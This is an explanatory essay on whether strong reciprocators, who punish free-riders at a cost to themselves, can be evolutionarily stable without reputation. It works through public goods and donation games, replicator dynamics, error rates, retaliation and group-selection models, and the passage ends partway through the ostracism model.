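# Strong reciprocity and indirect reciprocity: are punishers of free-riders evolutionarily stable without reputation?

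## Two kinds of reciprocity and what it means for a strategy to be stable

Strong reciprocity is a disposition to cooperate and to punish people who do not, at a personal loss and even when no repayment can be expected. Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation, in which people help those with a good reputation and are helped in return by third parties. Biologists, anthropologists and economists have proposed both as explanations of why humans cooperate so much with people who are not their relatives. They disagree about whether a population of strong reciprocators could last, since people who cooperate without punishing avoid the losses that punishers bear.

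Suppose a foraging band of twenty people hunt together and divide the meat equally, but one of them stays in camp and still eats his share. Somebody could confront him or drive him out, but whoever does it risks a fight, and if he starts hunting, the whole band eats better, including those who did nothing. In *The Evolution of Strong Reciprocity*, the economists Bowles and Gintis (2003) model bands of this kind as they suppose them to have been in the late Pleistocene. Such a band has no chief or court, so its members have to enforce the rules themselves. Many members are unrelated, which rules out helping one's kin as the explanation. There is little property to confiscate and no fixed residence in which to lock anyone up, so Bowles and Gintis treat ostracism as the main penalty.

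### Strong, direct and indirect reciprocity

The standard definition comes from Gintis (2000), *Strong Reciprocity and Human Sociality*, which defines a strong reciprocator as anyone with a built-in tendency to cooperate and to punish those who do not, even when neither kinship nor reciprocal altruism can justify doing so. Reciprocal altruism is the older name for direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you are likely to help me later. Bowles and Gintis (1998) had instead distinguished strong reciprocity by motive, contrasting it with a "weak" kind that includes tit-for-tat (copying whatever one's partner did last), exchange under complete contracts, and any other mutually beneficial cooperation that self-regarding preferences can account for.

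People can punish for reasons unrelated to the evolutionary benefit of punishing. A woman may punish a shirker out of anger, with no thought of gain, though that temper may still have benefited her ancestors, on average, over their lifetimes. Evolutionary models include only the benefit, so the question is whether punishers gain enough to stay in the population.

Direct reciprocity needs the same two people to meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) pointed out in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* that selection can also favour helping people who have helped others, even if the same two people never meet again. This is indirect reciprocity. For example, when a hunter who always does his share breaks an ankle, people he has never helped bring him food. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009)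 compare direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency.

The same three authors doubt that costly punishment is a separate mechanism. They argue that punishing you for cheating me is direct reciprocity, while punishing you for cheating somebody else is indirect reciprocity. They think most human punishment comes with the expectation of a delayed material gain. One common definition in biology includes this gain. According to *Punishment* (2019), Clutton-Brock and Parker reserved the word for cases in which a victim accepts a temporary loss to harm a cheat, who then treats that victim better. Strong reciprocity theorists mean cases where the punisher can expect no such gain, because the cheat will never deal with the punisher again and nobody is tracking reputations.

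### Two games

Nearly all the models in this dispute use one of two games, or join them together.

In the public goods game, each of n group members can contribute at a cost c. Each contribution produces a benefit b, which is divided equally among all members, whether they contributed or not. Bowles and Gintis used n = 20, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, measured in fitness (roughly, expected offspring). If all 20 members contribute, each gains 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.10. If one shirks, everyone's share of the benefits falls to 0.19. The shirker keeps all of it, while the 19 contributors each gain only 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09.

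A member who contributes gains only b/n = 0.01 from that contribution and loses 0.1 by making it, so shirking is better by 0.09 however many others are working. If everyone reasons this way, everyone gets nothing. An expected penalty of more than 0.09 for shirking would make working the better choice, so punishment looks like a natural remedy.

In the donation game, a donor can give up c so that a recipient gains b, where b is larger than c. *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2004) uses c = 1 and b = 2 in its figures. Suppose two people each take a turn as donor with these values. If both help, each nets 1. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither helps, both get 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because refusing saves the donor 1 whatever the other person does, but two people who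 both refuse end up worse off than two who both help.

A donor can refuse to help one particular person, but a hunter who stops hunting to spite the shirker also takes meat away from the other eighteen. In the public goods game on its own, players therefore cannot withhold cooperation from a single free-rider, and anyone who wants to act against one has to give up some of their own payoff to impose another sanction. Panchanathan and Boyd avoid this problem by having the same group play a public goods game first and then many rounds of mutual aid.

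### Punishers, cooperators and defectors

Three strategies recur. Defectors never contribute, help or punish. Unconditional cooperators always contribute or help, and never punish anyone or refuse to help. Punishers contribute, and also accept a loss k to impose a loss p on those who do not.

Models of punishment differ in their details. In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026), a punisher fines every defector in the group and loses some payoff with each fine, so it loses heavily in a group full of defectors. In the model of Bowles and Gintis, each punisher watches one randomly chosen member per period and loses k = 0.1 if it catches that member shirking. Their third type, unlike a plain defector, works just as much as the threat of ostracism makes worthwhile, and doesn't shirk at all when there are enough punishers.

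Punishers face the second-order free-rider problem. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) observe in *Why People Punish Defectors*, deterring defectors is itself a public good. Unconditional cooperators benefit from it without helping to punish. In the band above, a hunter who gives up 0.1 to drive out the shirker finishes at −0.01, while hunters who leave the punishing to someone else finish at 0.09.

### How frequencies change

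To get from payoffs to evolution, modellers need a rule for how strategies spread. The usual one is the replicator equation. If x is the share of the population using some strategy, W is what that strategy earns on average, and W̄ is the average over the whole population, then

dx/dt = x (W − W̄).

A strategy spreads if it earns more than the average and declines if it earns less, at a speed that depends on the size of the gap and on how common the strategy already is. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) divides the right-hand side by W̄, which changes the speed but not the direction. The equation assumes a very large population whose members meet at random. The same dynamics can arise without genetic inheritance when people copy the habits of their more successful neighbours, and many of the models here are about culture.

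Suppose a share x of the population always helps in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and the rest never do. Helpers earn 2x − 1 and defectors earn 2x, so the population average is x. The equation then gives dx/dt = −x(1 − x), which is negative for every mixture of the two. Even if 99 per cent of the population starts as helpers, their share falls towards zero.

### Three senses of "stable"

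The biologist John Maynard Smith's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is the strictest of the senses in use. Write π(x | y) for the payoff to strategy x when it meets strategy y. A strategy σ is an ESS if, against every alternative μ, one of these holds:

- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), so that the newcomer does worse against the incumbents than they do against one another; or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so that the two tie against incumbents, but the incumbents do better against the newcomer than newcomers do against each other.

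Equivalently, according to the Encyclopedia, there is an invasion barrier, a share of the population below which newcomers earn strictly less than incumbents.

An example shows how stable punishing is. As before, b = 2 and c = 1. A punisher gives up k = 0.5 to take p = 2 from any partner who fails to help. Ohtsuki and colleagues use the same four values in one of their examples. Each entry in the table is the row strategy's payoff against the column strategy.

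| | Punisher | Unconditional cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punisher | 1 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Defector | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Defection is an ESS, because among defectors a defector gets 0, a lone cooperator gets −1 and a lone punisher gets −1.5. Defectors can't invade a population of punishers either, since a lone defector gets 0 while the punishers get 1. If these were the only two strategies, each would be an ESS, and which one a population ended up with would depend on its history. Showing that a strategy is stable once everybody uses it therefore doesn't show how it could have become common, and some of the models discussed below do only one of the two.

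When a population contains only punishers and unconditional cooperators, there is nobody to punish, so the two strategies behave identically. All four of their payoffs against each other are 1, so neither ESS condition holds for punishers. Game theorists call such a strategy neutrally stable, meaning that no rare newcomer can do better than it but some can do equally well. Under the replicator equation, the relative frequencies of strategies with equal payoffs do not change. In real populations, which are finite, they change at random, a process called neutral drift.

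How much protection a tie in payoffs gives a strategy depends on which other strategies can invade after drift. In a discussion paper on repeated games, van Veelen used the term "indirect invasion" for a two-step process in which a newcomer with no advantage spreads by luck and thereby gives a second newcomer an advantage. *In and out of equilibrium I* (2016) proves that in repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, every equilibrium can be indirectly invaded if play is likely enough to continue. *Robustness against indirect invasions* (2012) separates strategies whose neutral rivals allow others to invade from those whose neutral rivals are harmless, and shows that mixtures with only harmless rivals are stable under the replicator equation. Punishers are in the first group, because defectors thrive among unconditional cooperators (the 2 in the bottom row). Adding reputation does not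 necessarily prevent indirect invasion. In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, Sasaki and Uchida (2025) combine punishment with reputation-based helping and find that a population using only their punishing strategy is generally still open to it. A tie is also the best case for punishers, since any accidental failure to cooperate gives them someone to punish, which lowers their payoff below that of unconditional cooperators.

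In the third sense, punishers are stable if they persist in a population divided into many groups, even if other types can invade them within a group. Bowles and Gintis concede that within a single group with no migration, the only state that reliably recovers from small disturbances is the one where everyone is selfish. They simulated twenty groups of twenty, linked by migration, with every member selfish at the start. Punishers spread from rarity, and in the long run punishers, cooperators and selfish members were present in roughly equal numbers. Bowles and Gintis explain that cooperators never take over the whole population because selfish members overrun them after they displace the punishers in a group.

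Henrich (2004) complained that the literature had become confused about what counts as an evolutionary "solution" to the puzzle of cooperation, and some of the disagreement over strong reciprocity reflects this confusion. A proof that punishers are not an ESS does not refute the claim that they persist across many groups, and a simulation in which they persist does not show that they are an ESS. Anyone who relies on such a simulation should also explain the group structure and migration rates that the result requires.

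### The sign of the cost

Refusing to help a free-rider and punishing one can both make free-riding unprofitable, and everyday English calls both "punishment", but they have opposite effects on how the actor fares against an unconditional cooperator, who helps everyone. With the values in the table, a donor who meets a known free-rider loses 1 by helping, 0 by refusing and 0.5 by punishing. The refuser therefore ends up c = 1 ahead of the cooperator. In a public goods game, the punisher has already contributed as much as the cooperator, and falls k behind with every sanction. *Punishment* accordingly treats withholding benefits from cheats as relatively unproblematic for evolutionary theory, and reserves the word for acts that leave the punisher worse off, at least for a time.

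When someone refuses to help, the group loses the b − c that the help would have created, and an onlooker who sees only the refusal may take the refuser for a defector. Whether refusing does the refuser little harm therefore depends on how reputations work, and in particular on whether people distinguish justified refusals from selfish ones.

It isn't always obvious which kind of reciprocity a sanction belongs to. In Bowles and Gintis's model, punishers ostracise shirkers and lose 0.1 in payoff each time they do. Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunner strategy also enforces cooperation by exclusion, but shunners keep what they would have given whenever they refuse to help a free-rider. Exclusion can mean driving a man out of camp, which might well end in violence, or not bringing him food when he is ill, which requires no sacrifice.

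## Why punishers lose ground to cooperators who do not punish

In a large population whose members meet at random, punishers never earn more than unconditional cooperators, and they earn less whenever there is somebody to punish. Cooperators therefore tend to replace them, and once too few punishers remain, defectors take over.

Let x, y and z be the shares of unconditional cooperators, defectors and punishers, so that x + y + z = 1. Let G be the benefit each person gets from other people's contributions. G rises and falls with the number of contributors, but it is the same for all three types. The cost c is now the net cost of contributing, after subtracting the part of the benefit that comes back to the contributor. A defector meets punishers in proportion to their share and so loses pz on average, while a punisher loses ky on average. (In groups of more than two, p is what a defector would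 lose if everyone else in the group were a punisher, and k is what a punisher would spend if everyone else were a defector.) The average payoffs are:

- unconditional cooperators: G − c
- defectors: G − pz
- punishers: G − c − ky

Punishers do worse than cooperators who do not punish by ky, where y is the share of defectors, so the two do equally well only when there are no defectors. Defectors do better than these cooperators by c − pz when z, the share of punishers, is below c/p. That threshold is 25 per cent for the values used from here on, c = 1, p = 4 and k = 0.5.

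Sethi and Somanathan (1996), in *The Evolution of Social Norms in Common Property Resource Use*, analysed a model of this form to explain how villagers and fishermen can avoid ruining a shared forest or fishing ground without state policing. They point out that k has no effect on the threshold, the number of punishers a population needs to resist defectors. A mixture of punishers and cooperators resists defectors if defectors would do worse in it, and nobody incurs k while defectors are absent. A lower k only slows the decline of punishers.

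The threshold depends on c, so it rises when free-riding becomes more tempting. Suppose that 40 per cent of a fishing village are punishers and the price of fish goes up, so that holding back costs each fisherman 2 instead of 1. The threshold rises to 50 per cent, so defectors spread. If the price later falls, cooperation does not return, because by then nearly everyone is a defector. Sethi and Somanathan use this to explain why a temporary shock can permanently destroy a custom that had protected a resource for generations.

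### Drift when nobody makes mistakes

If everyone who means to contribute succeeds and there are no defectors, punishers and cooperators both earn G − c, whatever their proportions. Even rare cooperators therefore do no worse than punishers, so punishers lack the invasion barrier that an ESS needs.

Sethi and Somanathan distinguish two weaker properties. An equilibrium is stable if a population that starts close to it stays close to it, and asymptotically stable if the population also returns to it. Universal defection is asymptotically stable, whereas a mixture in which the share of punishers exceeds c/p is only stable. If a few defectors enter such a mixture, they die out, but the population settles at a slightly different mixture from the one it started with.

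Chance alone can greatly change the mix of types in such a population. When two types earn the same, the probability that a new type reaches a given share before dying out is its starting share divided by that target share. In a population of 1,000 punishers, the type of a single cooperator who does not punish therefore has a 1 in 750 chance of growing to 75 per cent. Most such mutants die out, but if they keep appearing, one type will eventually spread enough to bring punishers down to the threshold, and defectors can then complete the indirect invasion. *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* (2014) describes the same sequence, in which a fully cooperative population loses a large part of its punishers by drift.

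Defectors also speed up the process when they fail to invade. Under the replicator equation the ratio of punishers to cooperators obeys

d/dt ln(z/x) = −ky,

so it falls whenever defectors are present, including while punishers are driving them out. Sasaki and Uchida (2013), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, a paper earlier than the one on integrated strong reciprocity, show where this leads. Each time a few defectors enter by mutation or migration, the contributors eliminate them and punishers end up slightly fewer. Repeated often enough, this takes the population past the threshold, after which the next defectors take over.

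Each incursion of defectors reduces the punishers' share only slightly. Rare defectors disappear at rate pz − c, so an incursion that begins with a share y₀ lowers ln(z/x) by about ky₀/(pz − c). If punishers make up 90 per cent of the population and 1 per cent of the population turns to defection, punishers lose about 0.02 percentage points relative to cooperators. About 2,300 incursions of that size would reduce punishers from 99 per cent to 25 per cent.

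### Selection against punishers when people make mistakes

In a box in their 2004 paper, Panchanathan and Boyd explain how mistakes put punishers at a disadvantage. When everyone contributes without error, punishers and cooperators who don't punish do equally well. But people who intend to contribute sometimes fail, for example because of sickness or an accident, and punishers lose fitness by punishing them. Selection then favours cooperators who don't punish, punishers decline, and eventually defectors can invade. Panchanathan and Boyd present this as a finding common to several earlier models of costly punishment.

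The box contains no equations, but the payoffs above need only a small change. Suppose that cooperators and punishers each fail to contribute at rate e, and that punishers treat a failure like any other defection. Someone who intends to contribute then pays c only a share 1 − e of the time and suffers punishment the rest of the time. The share of people who have failed to contribute, deliberately or not, is y + e(1 − y). The payoffs become:

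- unconditional cooperators: G − (1 − e)c − epz
- defectors: G − pz
- punishers: G − (1 − e)c − epz − k[y + e(1 − y)]

Even with no defectors, punishers now earn ke less than cooperators. A cooperator who appears in a population of punishers has a strict advantage from the start, so punishers are not even neutrally stable.

Defectors are ahead of cooperators by (1 − e)(c − pz). Errors reduce what cooperators lose on average by contributing, and they also narrow the difference in punishment, because cooperators who fail to contribute are punished too. Both fall by the same proportion, so the threshold is still c/p. This result assumes that punishers never fail to punish. In *Counterpunishment revisited* (Wolff 2009), punishers forget to punish as often as they forget to contribute, which raises the threshold to c/((1 − e)p), or 26.3 per cent for an error rate of 5 per cent.

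A punisher who forgave unintended failures to contribute would again do as well as a cooperator who doesn't punish. But free-riders could also claim to be ill, and checking their excuses would take effort that non-punishing cooperators don't spend.

### A worked example

Let e = 0.05, so that one contribution in twenty fails, and keep c = 1, p = 4 and k = 0.5. The handicap ke is 0.025. While defectors are absent or very rare, the share of punishers follows

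dz/dt = −0.025 z(1 − z),

which means that ln(z/(1 − z)) falls by 0.025 per unit of time. At 99 per cent punishers it is 4.595, and at 25 per cent it is −1.099. The time needed is therefore 5.694/0.025, or about 228 units.

| Units of time | Punishers | Cooperators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% |
| 96 | 90% | 10% |
| 184 | 50% | 50% |
| 228 | 25% | 75% |

For most of this period, cooperation looks secure. Everyone who can contribute does so, and any defector who appears does badly. At the threshold, defectors earn as much on average as cooperators, and because punishers are still declining, defectors soon earn more. Defectors' share of the population starts to grow slightly earlier, when punishers fall to 25.2 per cent, because the population average includes the slightly lower payoffs of punishers. If one person in a thousand is a defector when punishers reach 25 per cent, defectors make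 up half the population about 26 time units later and more than 95 per cent after 30. Punishers decline faster as defectors spread, because they have many more people to punish.

Once defectors have taken over, rare punishers cannot spread. Among defectors, a defector gets 0, a lone cooperator gets −0.95, and a lone punisher gets −1.45. The punisher contributes alone and loses more by punishing everyone it meets, while barely reducing each defector's payoff. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers do better when their frequency, z, exceeds (c + k)/(p + k), which is one third without errors and 34 per cent with them. A mutation or a new arrival adds one punisher at a time, far too few to reach that threshold.

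Sasaki and Uchida model groups of five in which each person can contribute 1 to a pot that is tripled and shared among all five, so each contribution leaves the contributor 0.4 worse off. Each punisher gives up 0.03 to take 0.5 from a defector. Even though punishers give up so little, defectors invade when fewer than 20 per cent are punishers, and punishers must make up about 25 per cent to displace defectors.

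### How strong the handicap is

The handicap of being a punisher is small when almost everyone obeys. If accidents happened once in a thousand contributions rather than once in twenty, the handicap would be 0.0005 and the fall from 99 to 25 per cent would take more than 11,000 units of time. Sethi and Somanathan rely on this. When punishers are common, defectors disappear quickly and punishing the few that remain is only a small handicap, so the defectors are gone before the share of punishers has fallen much.

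How long a unit of time lasts depends on how much the game affects people's lives. Panchanathan and Boyd give everyone a baseline fitness of 100 in one of their figures. On that scale, a payoff lead of 1 is a reproductive lead of about 1 per cent per generation, so 228 units are roughly 23,000 generations. The punishers' handicap is then only 0.025 per cent of fitness. By a rule of thumb from population genetics, selection outweighs drift when the relative difference in fitness exceeds about one over the population size, so drift would affect the punishers' fate more than selection in a population smaller than about 4,000. If strategies spread by people copying successful neighbours rather than by reproduction, a unit may last months.

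If punishers have only a small disadvantage, other forces can also offset it. Sethi and Somanathan acknowledge that if only defectors keep reappearing, the population drifts out of the range in which defectors cannot spread. But they also consider a population in which a small share of members is continually replaced by newcomers, divided equally among the three types. In their numerical example, the population settles at about 56 per cent cooperators who do not punish and 44 per cent punishers, with fewer than 1 per cent defectors. Punishers survive because they are the rarer of the two cooperative types, so the same number of newcomers increases their numbers by a larger proportion. Panchanathan and Boyd cite Sethi and Somanathan when they list mutation among the proposed solutions to the second-order free-rider problem.

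Newcomers can sustain punishers only in the absence of errors. With c = 1, p = 4, k = 0.5 and newcomers arriving slowly, the same arrangement without errors would hold punishers at 40 per cent, comfortably above the threshold, because new punishers arrive at the same rate as the defectors they punish. Errors at a rate of 5 per cent add a loss that does not shrink when newcomers are few, and the mixed equilibrium disappears. The equilibrium also requires people to become punishers as readily as they become defectors, an assumption about psychology or culture that the model does not explain.

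### What the argument assumes

The population mixes at random, so a punisher is no more likely than a defector to have punishers around it. If individuals tend to meet others of their own type, punishers live among fewer defectors and benefit more from the cooperation they enforce. They still earn less than cooperators within any one group, as Bowles and Gintis also find, but they may earn more on average across the whole population, in which case the claim that punishers never beat cooperators fails. According to *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), spatial structure alone may solve the second-order problem.

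*Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012) points out that dividing a population into groups leaves the second-order free-rider problem in place inside each group. The problem also affects defectors who give up some of their payoff to punish cooperators, since other defectors can keep that payoff. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) finds that this helps cooperative punishers in a spatial model. Ordinary defectors displace punishing defectors wherever cooperative punishers are nearby, so cooperative punishers can survive or even take over. Elsewhere, punishing defectors have nobody to punish, and the two kinds of defector do equally well.

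The argument also assumes that strategies spread only according to payoff. If people sometimes copy whatever is most common, punishers gain from being the majority, and the conclusion that selection removes them can fail. Wolff calculates how often people would have to follow the majority for punishers to be an ESS. When punishment is severe enough to deter defection, the answer is

ke/(c + k + ke),

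or 1.6 per cent of the time in the worked example. That is a low requirement, and it follows directly from the smallness of the handicap. It protects punishers only once they are already common, though. While they are rare, following the majority counts against them.

Another assumption is that punishing brings the punisher no private gain. Sasaki and Uchida drop this assumption by replacing fines with exclusion from a shared pot, so that turning away a free-rider leaves the excluder a larger share. In their five-person game, a lone excluder among four defectors keeps the whole tripled contribution of 3. After paying 1 to contribute, it is 2 ahead, so it beats the defectors if turning each one away costs less than 0.5. Rare excluders can then invade a population of defectors, but rare punishers never can. When excluders are not too common, each new incursion of defectors increases the excluders'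 share of the population relative to cooperators, the reverse of what happens with fines. Both results weaken if excluding is harder than the basic model assumes. An excluder who can turn away only one defector cannot invade a population of defectors, and if watching for free-riders has its own cost, cooperators again do better than excluders.

Punishing can also benefit the punisher when play is repeated, because a defector who reforms will cooperate in later rounds. *When Punishment Pays* argues that punishment is self-interested under a wide range of the conditions common in economic experiments. If so, there is no second-order dilemma to solve, which undermines the claims that punishers fall behind and that they cannot return. But a punisher who gains from a partner's later cooperation is practising direct reciprocity, so this argument does not support punishment by people who can expect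 nothing in return.

Finally, unconditional cooperators must be among the possible mutants. Without them, punishers facing only defectors are an ESS in the worked example, with or without errors, because a lone defector among punishers loses 4, while the punishers each lose about 1.2 from contributing, being punished for accidents and punishing others. But excluding cooperators would be hard to justify, since a punisher becomes one just by ceasing to punish. A modeller could let punishers fine cooperators for failing to punish, but *Preemptive punishment and the emergence of sanctioning institutions* notes that the same problem then arises with people who punish free-riders but leave others to fine non-punishers.

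Everyone in the model also has to play the game. If people can opt out for a modest fixed income, punishers may recover, and *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* reports that this option is essential to sustaining cooperation in voluntary games.

### Retaliation against punishers

The calculations so far assume that nobody retaliates. Suppose instead that everyone who is punished retaliates with equal force, giving up k to take p from the punisher. The punisher then loses k + p = 4.5 for each act of punishment instead of 0.5. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the punishers' handicap rises from 0.025 to 0.225. Defectors also lose k when they retaliate, which lowers the threshold slightly, to 1/4.5, or 22 per cent. Even so, punishers fall from 99 per cent to the threshold in about 26 units instead of 228. If retaliation is common, the argument that punishers lose little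 in an orderly society is much weaker.

Wolff's 2009 model combines retaliation with a tendency to copy the majority. Punishers who retaliate in turn need more majority-copying to be stable than they would without retaliation, while punishers who let retaliation pass need less. The second result comes from how the model scales payoffs. People judge a difference in payoff relative to the largest difference possible, and feuds increase that maximum by making the worst outcome much worse, so the punishers' ordinary handicap counts for less. The result is therefore not good evidence that the threat of revenge helps punishers.

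In the same model, a small change in how vengeful people are can change the outcome. In one simulation, 67.5 per cent of the population start as punishers, the rest are split equally between cooperators and defectors, and anyone punished has one chance to retaliate. The population ends in defection if 37 per cent of people are retaliators, but in cooperation if 36 per cent are. Wolff suggests that such small differences between groups of subjects could explain why some laboratory experiments find that retaliation destroys cooperation and others do not.

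That model assumes that retaliators exist, although a retaliator only loses by hitting back if the two people never meet again. Three years later Wolff, in *Retaliation and the role for punishment in the evolution of cooperation*, explained how retaliation could spread. Groups of three play repeatedly, and each round is followed by another with probability w. Punishers stop punishing once somebody has hit back, and from then on they contribute as long as at least one other member contributed in the previous round. Conditional cooperators follow that rule from the start and never punish. Retaliators never contribute and always hit back. The fourth type, reluctant cooperators, defect at first and start cooperating when someone punishes them.

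A retaliator facing two punishers pays 2(p + k) once and then free-rides in peace. A punisher in the same group goes on contributing, at a total expected cost of c/(1 − w). Retaliators therefore invade when

c/(1 − w) > 2(p + k).

With Wolff's values of c = 1, p = 1.5 and k = 0.5, retaliators succeed when the chance of another round is above 75 per cent. Long relationships usually favour cooperation, but here they favour players who accept an early loss to show that they will resist. Below 75 per cent, punishers can hold off retaliators, but conditional cooperators still do as well as punishers and can replace them by drift.

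Repetition also lets punishers invade a population of reluctant cooperators, because the people they reform contribute in later rounds. When mutations are rare and the chance of another round is moderate, the population cycles. Punishers establish cooperation, cooperators who don't punish replace them, and retaliators then invade. Once few punishers are left to resist, retaliators lose ground to reluctant cooperators, and punishers can spread again. Periods of defection tend to last longer than periods of cooperation.

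When further rounds are more likely, a lasting mixture of strategies can form. With b = 4 and an 80 per cent chance of another round, half the population cooperates in the first round and 37.5 per cent in later ones, and no punishers remain. If mutation at a rate of 1 per cent keeps reintroducing punishers, those figures rise to 60.4 and 52.9 per cent. In Wolff's model, punishers can thus start or increase cooperation, but even a tiny mutation rate prevents them from keeping the whole population cooperative, because punishing lowers their payoff and lets cooperators who do not punish spread.

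## The defence from competition between groups

Theorists of strong reciprocity accept that, within a group, punishers lose ground to cooperators who do not punish whenever there is someone to punish. But they argue that once few punishers remain, free-riders multiply, the hunt brings in less, and the group shrinks, breaks up or loses a war. People from groups that still have punishers then replace it. If this happens often enough, punishers can decline inside every mixed group and still keep a steady share of the whole population.

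Suppose there are two bands of 100 people. Punishers make up 80 per cent of the first and 20 per cent of the second, so they are half of the total population. Over a generation, their share falls by one percentage point in each band, to 79 and 19 per cent. But the first band, where few people shirk, grows to 110, while the second shrinks to 90, so there are now 104 punishers among the 200 people, or 52 per cent. Their overall share cannot keep rising for ever with the same two bands, because it keeps falling within each. Some process must keep producing groups with a high share of punishers, and theorists have proposed several.

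### Crises in which nobody can expect repayment

In his 2000 paper, Gintis offered a simple model of how strong reciprocity could have emerged. It begins with direct reciprocity. Self-interested people ordinarily contribute if the group would otherwise expel them, because an expelled member loses all future shares of the meat. But when war, disease or famine is likely to scatter the group, they can no longer count on those future shares, so they stop contributing just when the others most need their help.

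*Explaining altruistic behavior in humans* (Gintis, Bowles and colleagues, 2003) illustrates the model with a simulation in which one period in ten is a crisis. A group has a 95 per cent chance of surviving an ordinary period and a 25 per cent chance of surviving a crisis. If crises strike at random, a member can expect about eight more periods with the group during an ordinary period, but only about two during a crisis. A member expelled during a crisis therefore loses about a quarter as much as one expelled in an ordinary period.

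Strong reciprocators punish shirkers whether or not they expect to gain from it later, so a group with enough of them keeps cooperating through a crisis. Even when they are rare in the population, chance will occasionally put enough of them in one group for it to outcompete the others. Strong reciprocators then spread until they reach an equilibrium share, which is larger when punishing harms the punisher less, and larger in groups of eight than in groups of forty. Gintis and colleagues suggest that the share for groups of eight would apply if each group consisted of a few families that passed the trait on reliably, which would make kinship part of the explanation.

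They also criticise the model themselves. It relies on direct reciprocity to explain cooperation in ordinary times, but direct reciprocity works badly in large groups, where nobody can withhold cooperation from a shirker without also withholding it from everyone else. The only stable rule of this kind is to contribute as long as all the others do, and a single lapse ends the cooperation. Another weakness is that, as Gintis and colleagues describe the model, strong reciprocators compete only with self-regarding types. The model includes nobody who cooperates unconditionally but leaves the punishing to others, so it doesn't address the second-order free-rider problem.

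### A handicap that shrinks as defectors disappear

In 2003, Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson published a model that includes unconditional cooperators and in which no one expects repayment. They noticed that where nobody punishes, a contributor earns c less than a defector, however many defectors there are. But the disadvantage of punishing shrinks as defectors become rare, so weak selection between groups may be enough to make up for it.

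Mesoudi re-created their model with public code in *Model 11*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution. There are 128 groups. At the start, one consists entirely of punishers and the other 127 entirely of defectors. In each period:

- Punishers and unconditional cooperators contribute at a cost of c = 0.2, but fail to do so by accident 2 per cent of the time.
- Punishers punish everyone in their group who failed to contribute, with k = 0.2 and p = 0.8.
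- Each person looks at somebody else, from the same group 99 times in 100, and is more likely to copy that person's strategy the better that person has done.
- Groups form random pairs, and each pair fights with a probability of 1.5 per cent. The group with fewer defections is more likely to win, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser.
- One person in a hundred switches to another strategy at random.

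When two groups fight, the first wins with probability 1/2 + (d₂ − d₁)/2, where d₁ and d₂ are the shares of people in each group who defected by not contributing. A group with 10 per cent defection therefore beats a group with 60 per cent three times out of four. The losers need not die, since they can disband and adopt the winners' customs. Each group has a 1.5 per cent chance of fighting per period, which Boyd and colleagues chose to match estimates of conflict between small-scale societies. At that rate, a group fights about once in 67 periods and, against equal opponents, loses about once in 133.

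With these values, an unpunished defector always earns 0.2 more than a contributor. A punisher earns about 0.1 less than an unconditional cooperator when half the group defects, but only about 0.004 less when all failures to contribute are accidental. Under the copying rule, a contributor who looks at an unpunished defector copies him about 56 per cent of the time. When failures are all accidental, a punisher who looks at an unconditional cooperator copies him barely more than half the time, about 50.1 per cent.

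The table shows the average share of people who were punishers or unconditional cooperators during the second half of a 2,000-period run.

| Group size | Change from the settings above | Cooperative types |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | 84% |
| 32 | None | 70% |
| 32 | No punishment | 10% |
| 32 | No fights between groups | 16% |
| 32 | 5% of copying is from other groups | 42% |

Each figure in the re-creation comes from a single run, so small differences mean little, but the large ones are clear. Boyd and colleagues averaged ten runs for each setting and tried groups of up to 256, while the re-creation stops at 64. Neither punishment nor conflict between groups sustains cooperation by itself. In both versions cooperation declines as groups get larger, and more frequent fighting offsets the decline. In the re-creation, cooperation survives even in groups of 64 when the chance of a fight is 3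 per cent.

Copying between groups seriously limits this defence. If people copy outsiders one time in twenty instead of one in a hundred, groups become more alike, which weakens selection between them. Neighbouring bands often intermarry, trade and visit each other, so the lower figure needs evidence.

Fights between groups don't directly favour punishers over unconditional cooperators. If neither group contains defectors, a group of punishers and a group of unconditional cooperators are equally likely to win. Punishers benefit only because defectors spread less easily among them. At the end of Mesoudi's simulation run with groups of four, most groups contained a single type. Punishers slightly outnumbered unconditional cooperators, but some groups still consisted entirely of unconditional cooperators.

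Gintis and colleagues argue that human institutions may have strengthened selection between groups. Food sharing and monogamy reduce differences in success within a group, so an individual loses less by helping the others. In simulations by Bowles, Choi and Hopfensitz, such institutions evolved together with behaviour that benefits the group, even though the institutions burdened the groups that adopted them. Without these institutions, the behaviour evolved only when groups were small, migration was low and conflict was very frequent.

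### Punishment by ostracism

In Bowles and Gintis's model of ostracism, an exile lives alone until another band takes him in, and bands do not fight wars. Their earlier working paper had only two types, reciprocators and people who maximised their own fitness. The fitness-maximisers had more offspring inside a band but were expelled more often, and the two effects could balance. In one simulation, fitness-maximisers made up 20 per cent of the population. The later model adds unconditional cooperators, whom nobody has reason to expel, and this makes it harder for punishers to survive.

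Let x, y and z be the shares of unconditional cooperators, selfish members and punishers in a band, and let h be the fraction of the time that a selfish member shirks. Average shirking in the band is then yh. Counting the loss of members through expulsion, the three types change in number at these rates:

- selfish members: (1 − yh)b − c(1 − h)² − zh
- unconditional cooperators: (1 − yh)b − c
- punishers: (1 − yh)b − c − kyh

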